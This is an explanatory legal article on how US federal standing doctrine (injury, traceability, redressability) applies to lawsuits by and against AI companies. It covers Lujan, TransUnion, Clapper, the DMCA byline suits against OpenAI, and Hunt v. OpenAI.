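# Article III Standing and Lawsuits Against AI Companies

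## What Article III requires and why

Standing is a plaintiff's entitlement to have a federal court decide a claim, whatever its merits. The requirement comes from Article III of the U.S. Constitution, which sets up the federal judiciary. The Supreme Court reads the article to require an injury, a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a court order would remedy the injury. Companies that build AI systems (developers) and organizations that use them on or for others (deployers) raise standing as a defense to end a suit before a judge considers what they did, but they must establish it themselves when they challenge a regulation.

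Article III extends the federal judicial power to "all Cases, in Law and Equity," that arise under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and to "Controversies" between certain kinds of parties, such as citizens of different states. It does not mention injury, causation or standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the leading US Supreme Court decision on standing, Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, conceded that the words "cases" and "controversies" settle little by themselves, since people also call a police investigation a case and a fight in Congress a controversy. He wrote that the Constitution depends here on a "common understanding" of which activities suit legislatures, executives and courts.

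Without a case or controversy, a federal court lacks jurisdiction, the power to decide, and must dismiss the suit, however strong it looks. The parties cannot waive this requirement, even by agreement, and a judge who notices the defect must raise it, even years into the case. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* had won in the trial court, which ordered a cabinet secretary to publish a new rule, and again on appeal. The Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether the old rule was lawful. A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction does not decide whether the defendant broke the law, and the plaintiff can sometimes bring the same claim in state court, which Article III does not bind.

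Standing is separate from the merits, which concern whether the defendant broke the law. When the Court let a New Jersey nonprofit go ahead with a challenge to a state subpoena in April 2026, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the justices were "not asked to decide the merits", as quoted in Religion Unplugged's *SCOTUS Unanimously Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers In NJ Case*. Standing is also separate from a cause of action, the legal rule that gives a person a claim. Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decisions gives individuals no right to sue and leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, as 葉 (2026) reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. If a landlord's scoring software wrongly turns away a tenant, most judges would accept that she has an injury, but she has no claim under that act. Another law, perhaps one against discrimination, may give her one. In *Lujan*, by contrast, Congress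 had given the plaintiffs a cause of action, but they still lacked standing.

### Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires every federal agency to consult the Secretary of the Interior or the Secretary of Commerce to make sure that the projects it funds are unlikely to jeopardize a listed species. In 1978 the two departments interpreted this duty to cover projects in foreign countries, but in 1986 they issued a rule limiting it to the United States and the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife and other conservation groups sued the Secretary of the Interior to restore the earlier interpretation.

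The groups had to show that the new rule hurt at least one of their members, so the case depended on the sworn statements of two members, Joyce Kelly and Amy Skilbred. Kelly had traveled to Egypt in 1986 and seen the habitat of the Nile crocodile, which she believed American-supervised work on the Aswan High Dam would damage. She intended to go back and hoped to see the crocodile itself. Skilbred had gone to Sri Lanka in 1981 and visited what later became the site of the Mahaweli development project, which the US Agency for International Development (AID) was helping to fund. She had seen no elephants or leopards on that trip and hoped to see some on the next. When lawyers asked her under oath when she would return, she said, "There is a civil war going on right now," and "Not next year, I will say," but gave no date.

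Scalia began with what he called the "irreducible constitutional minimum" of standing. The plaintiff must have suffered an *injury in fact*, the invasion of a legally protected interest that is concrete (real, not abstract), particularized (affecting the plaintiff personally and individually), and actual or imminent rather than conjectural. The injury must be *fairly traceable* to the conduct the plaintiff complains of, not to the independent choices of someone not before the court. And it must be likely, not merely speculative, that a favorable decision would *redress* the injury.

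Kelly and Skilbred failed to show an imminent injury. Scalia was willing to assume that the projects threatened the animals, and he accepted that the wish to watch a species, even for purely esthetic reasons, is an interest courts protect. But "some day" intentions, with no concrete plans or date, were not enough. Under one of the groups' broader theories, anyone with a professional interest in a species could sue over a threat to it anywhere on earth. Scalia answered that this would give an elephant keeper at the Bronx Zoo standing to sue because an aid official had skipped a consultation about Sri Lanka, which he called "beyond all reason".

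Scalia also thought that no order from the trial court could have helped the two women. The agencies that funded the projects were not parties to the suit and apparently denied that the Secretary's rule bound them. AID had supplied less than 10 percent of the Mahaweli money, and the groups had offered no evidence that the project would stop, or do less harm, without it. Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that AID's share came to $170 million, in a country with a gross national product of less than $6 billion. A majority accepted redressability as one of the three elements of standing, but only Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices White and Thomas joined Scalia's demanding application of it, leaving that part of the opinion with four of nine votes.

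The plaintiffs' remaining argument relied on the act's citizen-suit clause, which lets "any person" sue to stop a violation. The appeals court had reasoned that this clause gave everyone a right to have agencies consult, so a failure to consult injured everyone. A majority of the US Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a plaintiff who wants only to see the government obey the law has a generalized grievance, a complaint that the whole public shares, and that Congress cannot turn it into a personal injury by calling it an individual right. Scalia cited a line of dismissals that began in 1922, when the Court refused to hear a citizen's challenge to how the states had ratified the Nineteenth Amendment.

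The holding has limits. Someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam may sue over a missing environmental study because the procedure protects a concrete interest of hers, even if she cannot prove that the study would stop the dam and the dam is years from completion. Plaintiffs may also sue over harms that many people share, and Scalia named mass fraud and mass torts as examples where many have suffered concrete harm. Congress may also create legal protection for real harms that previously had no legal remedy. Scalia wrote that the injury requirement must hold "in suits against the Government, at least", which left open how much freedom Congress has when the defendant is a private company. The Court has since applied the requirement to suits against private defendants.

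Justices Anthony Kennedy and David Souter supplied the votes that made a majority, so Kennedy's separate opinion, which Souter joined, matters more than most concurrences. Kennedy granted that it "may seem trivial" to ask the two women for airline tickets, and he would not rule out the wider theories in some other case. He also wrote that Congress can "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" where courts had seen none before, provided that it identifies the injury and connects it to the people it allows to sue. Congress had done neither in the Endangered Species Act, which allowed "any person" to sue. If Congress ever wanted members of the public to enforce an AI safety statute in federal court, Kennedy's opinion is the closest thing to drafting guidance. Under his approach, the statute should name the harm and say who suffers it when a company breaks the rule. It is less clear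 how far courts would defer to such a statute today.

Three justices thought that the plaintiffs had standing. John Paul Stevens still voted against them, because he thought the duty to consult did not apply outside the United States. In his view, a person attached to a species is injured when the animals die, even if she has not planned a trip to see them, just as a death in the family hurts a relative who had no visit coming up. Blackmun, joined by Sandra Day O'Connor, called the demand for concrete plans "an empty formality", since little prevented either woman from buying a plane ticket. He described the majority opinion as a "slash-and-burn expedition" through the law of environmental standing.

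### What a plaintiff must prove, and when

The plaintiff must show all three elements, and the burden grows as the case proceeds. In the complaint, general allegations of injury may be enough, because judges presume at that stage that specific facts support them. If the defendant asks for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial, on the ground that no fact worth trying is in dispute), the plaintiff must offer affidavits or other evidence of specific facts, which the judge takes as true. At trial, the plaintiff must prove those facts if the defendant contests them.

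Someone who sues a chatbot company over leaked conversations can start by alleging that hers were among them. A year or two later, she will need evidence, such as server records, to support that claim. A ruling for the plaintiff on a motion to dismiss does not settle whether she has standing, and news reports that a judge has "found standing" in an AI case often mean only that the complaint got past the first and easiest stage.

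*Lujan* was decided on summary judgment, which partly explains why the justices disagreed so sharply. Scalia thought the affidavits lacked the necessary facts. Blackmun thought the majority had weighed the evidence when it should only have asked whether a reasonable factfinder could believe that Kelly or Skilbred would go back. He had a point about the women's past visits and conservation careers, which do make a return more likely than it would be for an average citizen. But Skilbred's own testimony makes his position hard to defend in her case.

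### The argument over separation of powers

*The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers*, which Scalia published in 1983 when he was a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, gives the fullest explanation of why a plaintiff must show an injury even if the government or a company has broken the law. He argued that because federal judges hold office for life and answer to no voters, they are well suited to protect individuals and minorities against the majority, but badly suited to tell the elected branches how to serve the majority. If a policy hurts a plaintiff more than it hurts everyone else, the court has some reason to suspect that the political process has overridden her interests. It has no such reason when the entire public shares her complaint, since the public can vote.

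Scalia therefore thought it a good thing that officials can leave a law unenforced when nobody in particular suffers, a conclusion many readers dislike. His example was the Sunday closing laws, which went unenforced long before legislatures repealed them. The Court adopted the general idea the next year in *Allen v. Wright*, declaring that standing rests on separation of powers. In *Lujan*, Scalia tied it to the President's Article II duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". He wrote that if Congress could let any citizen sue over any official lapse, it would transfer that duty from the President to the courts.

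William Fletcher, then a law professor and later a federal appeals judge, had attacked the test in *The Structure of Standing* (1988). He objected to the phrase "in fact". A person who is sincerely distressed that officials are ignoring the law has in fact been hurt. Judges who say this distress is not an injury are deciding which harms should count legally, while claiming to report a fact. Fletcher proposed that courts instead ask whether the particular statute or constitutional provision gives the plaintiff a right to enforce it. Congress would then decide who may sue over the duties it created. Stevens's comparison with a death in the family shows the force of Fletcher's objection, since Stevens and Scalia hardly disagreed about what Skilbred would feel.

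Cass Sunstein added a historical argument in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992). He argued that English courts had heard some suits from people with no personal stake, and that the first Congresses passed statutes that let an uninjured informer sue a lawbreaker and keep part of the penalty. The Court did not adopt "injury in fact" as its test until 1970. Sunstein concluded that the modern justices had invented a constitutional limit and were using it to override Congress in the name of judicial restraint. He also read the Take Care Clause differently, arguing that it obliges the President to carry out the law, so a suit to make an agency do what Congress told it to do takes nothing from him that he was entitled to keep. Blackmun argued similarly in his dissent that the power the majority claimed to be saving from the courts had come from Congress, and that the decision moved it to the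 executive.

Defenders of the test reply on both points. In *Does History Defeat Standing Doctrine?* (2004), Ann Woolhandler and Caleb Nelson found that nineteenth-century American courts distinguished private rights from public ones and often turned away private litigants who had not been harmed personally. They argued that this history fails to refute the modern test, but not that it compels it. The cases Scalia cited from the 1920s and 1930s also predate 1970, although Congress had not authorized the plaintiff to sue in any of them. Defenders also argue that the reward gave informers a stake in the outcome, and the Court has since held that such plaintiffs sue on a claim the government has partly assigned to them.

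That last answer weakens the structural argument. Scalia himself distinguished the case in which Congress offers "a cash bounty for the victorious plaintiff". If a bounty is enough for standing, Congress can recruit members of the public as enforcers by paying them, and it is difficult to see how the payment protects the President's control over enforcement. The history doesn't settle the dispute. On structure, the critics seem to have the stronger argument where Congress has plainly authorized the suit, and Scalia where it has not. The argument about courts supervising the executive is also somewhat weaker when the defendant is an AI company rather than an agency. The remaining concern is accountability, since unelected private plaintiffs would choose which violations to pursue.

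### Who gets into court

The test is easier to meet for people the government regulates than for people who want it to regulate someone else more. When the government acts against somebody, Scalia wrote in *Lujan*, there is "ordinarily little question" that the action injures him and that a judgment against it would help. When a plaintiff complains that the government has regulated somebody else too little, standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish, because the harm depends on what that other party decides to do.

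In 2026, the US Supreme Court applied the favorable half of this rule to a subpoena. New Jersey's attorney general had served it on First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit, in 2023 to obtain personal information about its donors, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). No court had yet enforced the subpoena, but the justices held unanimously that issuing it was already an injury because it would deter donors from associating with the group, as Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. The Court reversed the lower-court judges, who had sided with the state on standing, and returned the case to the appeals court.

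AI companies have been quick to use the same position. A 2024 Colorado act required developers and deployers to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general on April 9, 2026, nearly three months before the act was due to take effect, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. Later that month, a magistrate judge ordered the state not to enforce the act until the court ruled on xAI's coming request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser had joined the motion to suspend the deadlines because legislators were considering replacing the act.

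They did replace the 2024 act, which never took effect. Its narrower successor takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The lawsuit was still pending in early October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an even clearer claim to standing when it sued federal agencies in March 2026, because the Pentagon had labeled the company itself a supply-chain risk.

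Getting into court does not guarantee winning there. xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before it took effect. The judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had shown no irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

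Suppose a Colorado resident thinks the state gave in too easily and wants a federal court to revive the 2024 act. She would have to show that a particular deployer is about to treat her unlawfully, that it would have behaved differently had the state enforced the act, and that an order against the attorney general would change its behavior in time to help her. Each step depends on a company that is not a party to the suit. Her prospects improve if she waits until a system has harmed her and sues the company that built or used it. Her case then depends little or not at all on the conduct of an independent third party, but she still has to show an injury of her own that a federal court will recognize.

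## Injury in fact: which harms from AI are concrete enough

Courts readily treat death, bodily injury and lost money as concrete injuries. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but it had little basis for denying that she had been injured. Even a small financial loss is enough, such as a three-dollar overcharge by a pricing algorithm.

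The difficult cases involve intangible harms, such as a false entry in a database, a face scanned without permission or a byline stripped from an article. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that such harms can be concrete, but that a statutory violation does not by itself prove concrete harm. Spokeo ran a search engine that assembled profiles of people from many databases. Thomas Robins said that his profile wrongly described him as married with children, in his fifties, well off and holding a graduate degree. The majority doubted that a wrong zip code alone could hurt anyone, and it sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether these errors were worse. The appeals court found that they were, because employers might read them. The Supreme Court had told judges to consult history and the views of Congress, but it said little about what to do when the two disagree.

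### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The Court answered that question in 2021, in a case about name-matching software. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses an add-on to its credit reports that flagged consumers whose names matched a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, not birth dates, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. When one of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer saw the flag and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name.

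Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, claiming mainly that TransUnion had not taken reasonable care to keep its files accurate. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which the appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, 5–4, that most of the class had no standing.

Everyone in the class had the same kind of flag in their file, and TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months for which the parties had figures. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the injury to those 1,853 people to defamation. TransUnion objected that its reports had only called people potential matches. That was true, but Kavanaugh did not require an exact duplicate of the old tort. There was no evidence that any business had received a report on the other 6,332. Defamation requires that someone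 besides the victim receive the statement, and Kavanaugh likened the unsent files to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. He also refused to award damages for the mere risk that TransUnion would send the reports later.

Two smaller claims concerned letters that TransUnion had sent to consumers in the wrong format. Only Ramirez had standing on those claims, because nobody had shown that any other class member had even opened the letters.

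Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. He started from the old distinction between public and private rights, under which people had to show damage if they sued over a duty owed to the public, but not if the defendant had violated their own rights. Thomas pointed out that the first copyright statute let authors collect without proving a financial loss. He reasoned that each consumer could sue because TransUnion owed each one a duty of care over that consumer's own file. Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate dissent, accepted that an injury must be concrete but would have deferred much more readily to Congress about which injuries are.

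Thomas seems to have the stronger historical argument. Kavanaugh used tradition to decide which harms count, but did not really show that tradition required a harm beyond the violation of a private right. His stronger reason was the separation-of-powers argument that Scalia had made in *Lujan*. Whatever its merits, the rule binds every federal court, and it matters a good deal for AI. Suppose a tenant-screening model wrongly labels an applicant a felon. The applicant has a concrete injury if a landlord receives the label, but probably not if it stays on the developer's server, even if the developer was equally careless in both cases.

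A chatbot may store no file on a person and still produce a falsehood about them when a user asks. In 2023 ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the claim, but it had reached a third party, unlike the credit files of the 6,332 class members who lacked standing in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. Walters sued in a Georgia state court and lost in 2025 on grounds of defamation law, not standing. Someone who finds a similar falsehood only by typing in her own name is closer to those class members, because she has no evidence that it reached anyone else.

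### The dispute over stripped bylines

Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news publishers, sued OpenAI in February 2024 under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section forbids removing copyright management information (CMI), meaning the author, title and copyright details attached to a work, if the remover has reason to know that this will help or conceal infringement. The publishers did not allege ordinary copyright infringement, probably because a publisher generally has to register an article before suing over a copy of it, and few online outlets had registered theirs. Most courts do not require registration for a CMI claim. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a successful claim over 4,000 articles would bring at least $10 million.

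The publishers alleged that thousands of their articles had gone into three training sets without this information, but not that ChatGPT had shown a user any particular article without it. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, dismissed the suit in November 2024. The publishers had compared their injury to infringement of copyright, a kind of property. McMahon (2024), in *Decision and Order*, replied that this section of the DMCA does not protect that property. A company could copy a whole article without violating the section if it kept the byline. Congress had wanted to prevent fraud and misinformation in electronic commerce, and she knew of no traditional harm that resembled removing a byline from a copy nobody sees. She quoted the majority's statement, "No concrete harm, no standing," because she thought the publishers were repeating the argument in Thomas's dissent.

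The plaintiffs had also asked for an order requiring OpenAI to remove their articles from its training sets. On this request, OpenAI conceded that publishing their work without credit would resemble several long-recognized legal wrongs, including "reverse passing off" (selling someone else's work as one's own). But Judge McMahon saw only a remote chance that ChatGPT, trained on a scrape of most of the internet, would reproduce one of their articles, and the plagiarism statistics in the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT.

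Two weeks later Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same courthouse, allowed a third news site, The Intercept, to pursue a nearly identical claim. He explained his reasons in February 2025, in an *Opinion and Order* available in full on FindLaw. Copyright is older than the Constitution, and Congress has repeatedly expanded it, adding musical compositions in 1831 and an author's control over derivative works in 1870. Rakoff saw the DMCA as another such expansion, and held that the harm was still interference with an author's property, even if the new right might be unfamiliar. OpenAI pointed out that the 6,332 class members in *TransUnion* had lost because nobody saw their files. Rakoff answered that *TransUnion* compared their harm to defamation, which requires publication, while an injury to property does not.

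Microsoft, OpenAI's codefendant, argued that losing credit for one's work is an injury to "moral rights", which American law, unlike French law, has traditionally refused to recognize. Rakoff called this the defendants' strongest objection and did not dispute the history. But he held that if an injury closely resembles one traditional harm, it does not matter that it also resembles one that courts used to reject.

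Judge Sidney Stein agreed with Rakoff in April 2025, in suits by the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and others. According to the Southern District of New York opinion (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that copyright management information was removed from their articles during training and that the articles later appeared without it in the models' answers. Stein found standing because DMCA claims and ordinary copyright claims both involve "an author's property right in his original work of authorship" (quoted in Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets*, 2025). He let the *Daily News* claim over removal proceed against OpenAI.

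The judges disagreed because *TransUnion* requires a close analogue but provides no method for choosing one. Rakoff seems right that an injury doesn't require publication. A person who secretly copies a diary has wronged its owner, even if he never shows it to anyone. But Rakoff did not fully answer McMahon's observation that the section permits copying. On the merits, he wrote that it was hard to see how removing bylines inside a private database would conceal infringement. The claim survived because ChatGPT might reproduce articles for its users, so it depended on the same outputs he had found unnecessary for standing.

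Stein took over the Raw Story case when a judicial panel combined the copyright suits against OpenAI. Raw Story asked him to bring its claim into line with those the court had upheld. He refused in June 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, and the publishers appealed. Whitford (2026) reported in *US appeals court considers link between stripping, copying in AI training* that the appeals judges at the March 2026 argument appeared reluctant to decide whether stripping CMI is an injury by itself and more interested in a narrower theory.

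On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, adopted the narrower theory and vacated the dismissal by two votes to one. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the publishers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI's method of removing the information itself made unauthorized copies of their articles, according to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). Courts have traditionally recognized unauthorized copying as an injury. The majority also ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint, according to a report by Raw Story (2026), one of the publishers. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

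The theory depends on how the software works. The Intercept's complaint describes a program called Dragnet, which separates the main text of a web page from footers and copyright notices and copies only the main text. A second program, Newspaper, can save the author and title, but OpenAI allegedly chose not to use that function so that its files would be consistent. On this account, the software removed the information by making a new copy without it, not by deleting it from a finished copy.

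Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing, in Faisal's summary, that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the information had stayed attached. This is a serious objection, since OpenAI could have kept every byline and still made just as many copies. McMahon made a related point in 2024, when she wrote that the publishers' real grievance was the use of their articles without payment. The best reply is probably that under Article III the defendant's conduct must have hurt the plaintiff, but the harm need not come from the unlawful aspect of that conduct. The Supreme Court took roughly this view in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), a challenge to a cap on liability for nuclear accidents, when it declined to require that a plaintiff's injury match the right she invokes.

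The majority did not decide whether removal alone is an injury, leaving that question for "another day." It would come up if, for example, a developer licensed a newspaper's archive, copied it with permission and then deleted the bylines. The newspaper could not rely on unauthorized copying, so a judge would have to choose between McMahon's reasoning and Rakoff's.

### Facts missing from the complaint

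The first two rulings may differ partly because of what the plaintiffs put in their complaints. Rakoff had found The Intercept's original complaint too vague and let it amend. The Intercept then counted 6,484 of its web addresses in a list OpenAI had published for one training set, and another 2,753 in a public re-creation of a set like one OpenAI allegedly used. It also attached three passages that a data scientist had got ChatGPT to reproduce. The *Times* attached more than 100 pages of such outputs to its complaint. Raw Story included no comparable example of its own work in its first complaint.

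In *MillerKing v. DoNotPay* (2023), a small Chicago law firm sued a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", an online service that drafted legal documents for subscribers. The firm accused DoNotPay of practicing law without a license and advertising falsely, and argued that the two competed for the same customers. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the suit for lack of standing because MillerKing had not alleged that DoNotPay's claims had lost it any clients or revenue, or harmed its reputation. Alleging the loss of even one client to DoNotPay would probably have been enough. The firm may well have been right about the advertising, since the Federal Trade Commission, which can act without showing that it was injured itself, later made DoNotPay pay $193,000 over similar claims.

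Privacy plaintiffs have had the same problem. The University of Chicago's medical center gave Google several years of patient records, with names removed, to develop software that would predict patients' medical needs. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued both. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that he lacked standing because he had not alleged that Google had identified him from the records or tried to. Google had other data that might have let it identify him, but its contract with the university forbade this, and the possibility alone did not give him standing.

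Even when the defendant can tell whose data it has, the data must be of a kind that people traditionally keep private. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a woman objected to a Microsoft tool that recorded her clicks and mouse movements on a pet-supply website. The federal appeals court in San Francisco found that this did not resemble the harms covered by the old privacy torts, which involve prying that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A user who told a chatbot about an abortion or a debt would have a much better case, but she would have to plead what she disclosed, at least in general terms, and who obtained it. A complaint saying only that an AI company collected "personal information" risks dismissal.

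### Whether Bost loosens the test

In January 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*. Illinois counts mail ballots sent on time that arrive up to two weeks after election day. Representative Michael Bost, who usually wins his district comfortably, argued that federal law forbids this. Chief Justice John Roberts held that a candidate has a concrete interest in the rules for counting votes in his own election, whether or not they reduce his votes or cost him money. The decision looks at first like a retreat from *TransUnion* because Roberts relied mainly on a candidate's stake in a fair contest, not on any close common-law counterpart.

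A plaintiff's lawyer could try to extend *Bost* to AI. A job applicant scored by an unlawful algorithm might argue that she, too, was entitled to a fair contest, even if she can't show that she would have got the job. But *Bost* gives that argument weak support, because Roberts emphasized what sets candidates apart from everyone else and did not overrule *TransUnion*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Kagan, would have relied on the money that Bost spent monitoring the late count, and she objected to a special standing rule for candidates. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made a similar objection in dissent. Since opinions on both sides of the result describe the rule as special to candidates, lower courts will probably treat it that way.

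An older precedent helps the applicant more. In a 1993 case about city contracts in Jacksonville, Florida, the Court held that a discriminatory barrier injures a bidder who is ready to compete, even if she might have lost without it. That case involved discrimination by a government, and whether it applies to a private employer's software is less settled, but it at least concerns people competing for work.

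### When the injury is not concrete enough

If a plaintiff files in federal court and fails to show injury in fact, the judge dismisses the suit, normally without prejudice, and she may file again elsewhere. If she filed in state court and the defendant moved the case to federal court, a step called removal, a federal statute requires the judge to send it back. The state court may then hear it, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that state judges need not follow the federal standing rules, even when they decide questions of federal law.

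This can reverse the usual roles, because companies often prefer federal court, especially for class actions, and the party that wants to be there must show that the plaintiff has standing. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), Illinois residents sued a company that had collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a facial recognition service. Illinois law forbids a company to profit from people's biometric data, and the state's highest court had already held that victims can sue without proving any further harm. The plaintiffs filed in state court and limited their class to people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation itself. Clearview moved the case to federal court, where it had to argue that the plaintiffs had a concrete injury. The federal appeals court in Chicago accepted the plaintiffs' position that they had no further injury and sent the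 case back to state court. Judge David Hamilton wrote separately that other people suing under the same provision might well have a concrete injury.

Plaintiffs who disclaim concrete harm to stay in state court give up compensation for that harm, and some states have injury requirements of their own. Copyright plaintiffs can't use this tactic because federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over their claims. That almost certainly includes suits over copyright management information, so Raw Story could not turn to a state court when McMahon dismissed its complaint. Consumers can bring Fair Credit Reporting Act claims in state court. Thomas observed in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company's victory might therefore work against it, since class actions for people like the 6,332 class members who lacked standing could continue in state courts, while defendants usually prefer federal judges.

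## Injury in fact: when a risk of future AI harm is enough

To stop an AI company before it hurts her, a plaintiff needs an injunction, a court order requiring the company to do something or to stop. In *TransUnion* the Supreme Court refused to award damages for a mere risk, but said a plaintiff can seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Two older tests determine how likely the harm must be.

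The stricter standard comes from *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They often spoke with people the government probably wanted to monitor, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five justices, required an injury that is "certainly impending" and found that the plaintiffs' claim of future injury rested on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target one of their contacts, use this law and not another power, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and pick up a conversation that included a plaintiff. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%. The money spent on flights did not establish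 standing either, because a plaintiff can't create standing by paying to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

Justice Stephen Breyer, for the four dissenters, replied that the future is always uncertain and that the government had already intercepted thousands of calls and emails involving one lawyer's client. Alito conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court said that either a "certainly impending" harm or a "substantial risk" of harm is enough. An Ohio commission had found probable cause that an anti-abortion group had broken a law against false campaign statements, and the group wanted to repeat the criticism of politicians that had led to that finding. It could sue without waiting to be prosecuted because the state had already acted against the same conduct.

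Neither test sets a numerical threshold for the risk. In practice, a record of similar past events helps a plaintiff a great deal, and a complaint that alleges only what a system could do usually fails. For example, users sued Google for turning on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, alleging that Gemini "could have" gleaned medical or financial details from their messages. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that this was not enough to show a concrete injury, according to Inside Class Actions, a legal blog.

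### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in May 2025. Representing himself, he asked a federal court to bar the company from offering its products in the state until it showed it had comprehensive safety measures in place. He had already failed to persuade state lawmakers to pass safety legislation. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to the current president or Congress.

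He brought only state-law claims, for public nuisance, three kinds of product liability, and breach of the public trust, a doctrine that requires Hawaii's government to protect natural resources. The complaint quoted warnings about advanced AI from experts and OpenAI's own leaders, and listed possible harms in Hawaii, including lost professional jobs, disrupted tourism, misuse of Hawaiian language and culture, and interference with elections. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

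Judge Jill Otake dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* in September 2025. She went through the complaint paragraph by paragraph and italicized the words "could", "may" and "potential". She held that none of the alleged harms was certainly impending under *Clapper* and found them too vague to be concrete.

Hunt's most unusual argument was that his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy gave him a personal stake. He said that Hawaii's Supreme Court accepts technical knowledge and long involvement in an issue as a particularized injury. Otake answered that federal courts apply a stricter rule. She cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a computer specialist had challenged the government's ability to launch nuclear missiles on a computer warning. The appeals court said his expertise was irrelevant. This seems the right reading of Article III, since an expert may understand a danger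 better than her neighbors without being more exposed to it. Otake also quoted a California judge who had reminded the plaintiffs in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, another suit over AI's risks to humanity, that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting," and had dismissed their case in 2024.

Her reasoning is more doubtful where she faulted Hunt for not showing that the risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. The Supreme Court does not require a plaintiff's injury to differ from other people's. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to make a pro-Israel lobbying group disclose its donors and spending. Millions of other voters lacked the same information, but Breyer, writing for the majority, held that a widely shared harm can still count if it is concrete, unlike an abstract interest in seeing the law obeyed. If an engineered virus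 killed half of Hawaii, each death would be a concrete and personal injury. A suit to prevent it might well fail because the virus is too unlikely, but the number of potential victims should not defeat it. The harms Hunt actually listed were mostly to the state's economy and culture, so he would probably have lost anyway.

Otake also doubted that an order against one company would help while its competitors kept operating. She gave Hunt until October 8 to amend everything except the public trust claim, and warned that because he is an attorney, he would get none of the leniency judges usually show people without a lawyer. He filed a new complaint and asked for a restraining order, and on October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*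 (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the company again argued that possible future harms are not injuries. Published reports of the case appear to stop there, so it is unclear how the judge ruled on the new complaint.

Hunt might have done better in state court, where a judge could have applied Hawaii's looser standing rules. His claims and his written defense of the suit both rested on Hawaii law, according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). If OpenAI had then moved the case to federal court, it would have had to argue that Hunt was injured, as Clearview did about the plaintiffs who sued it in Illinois.

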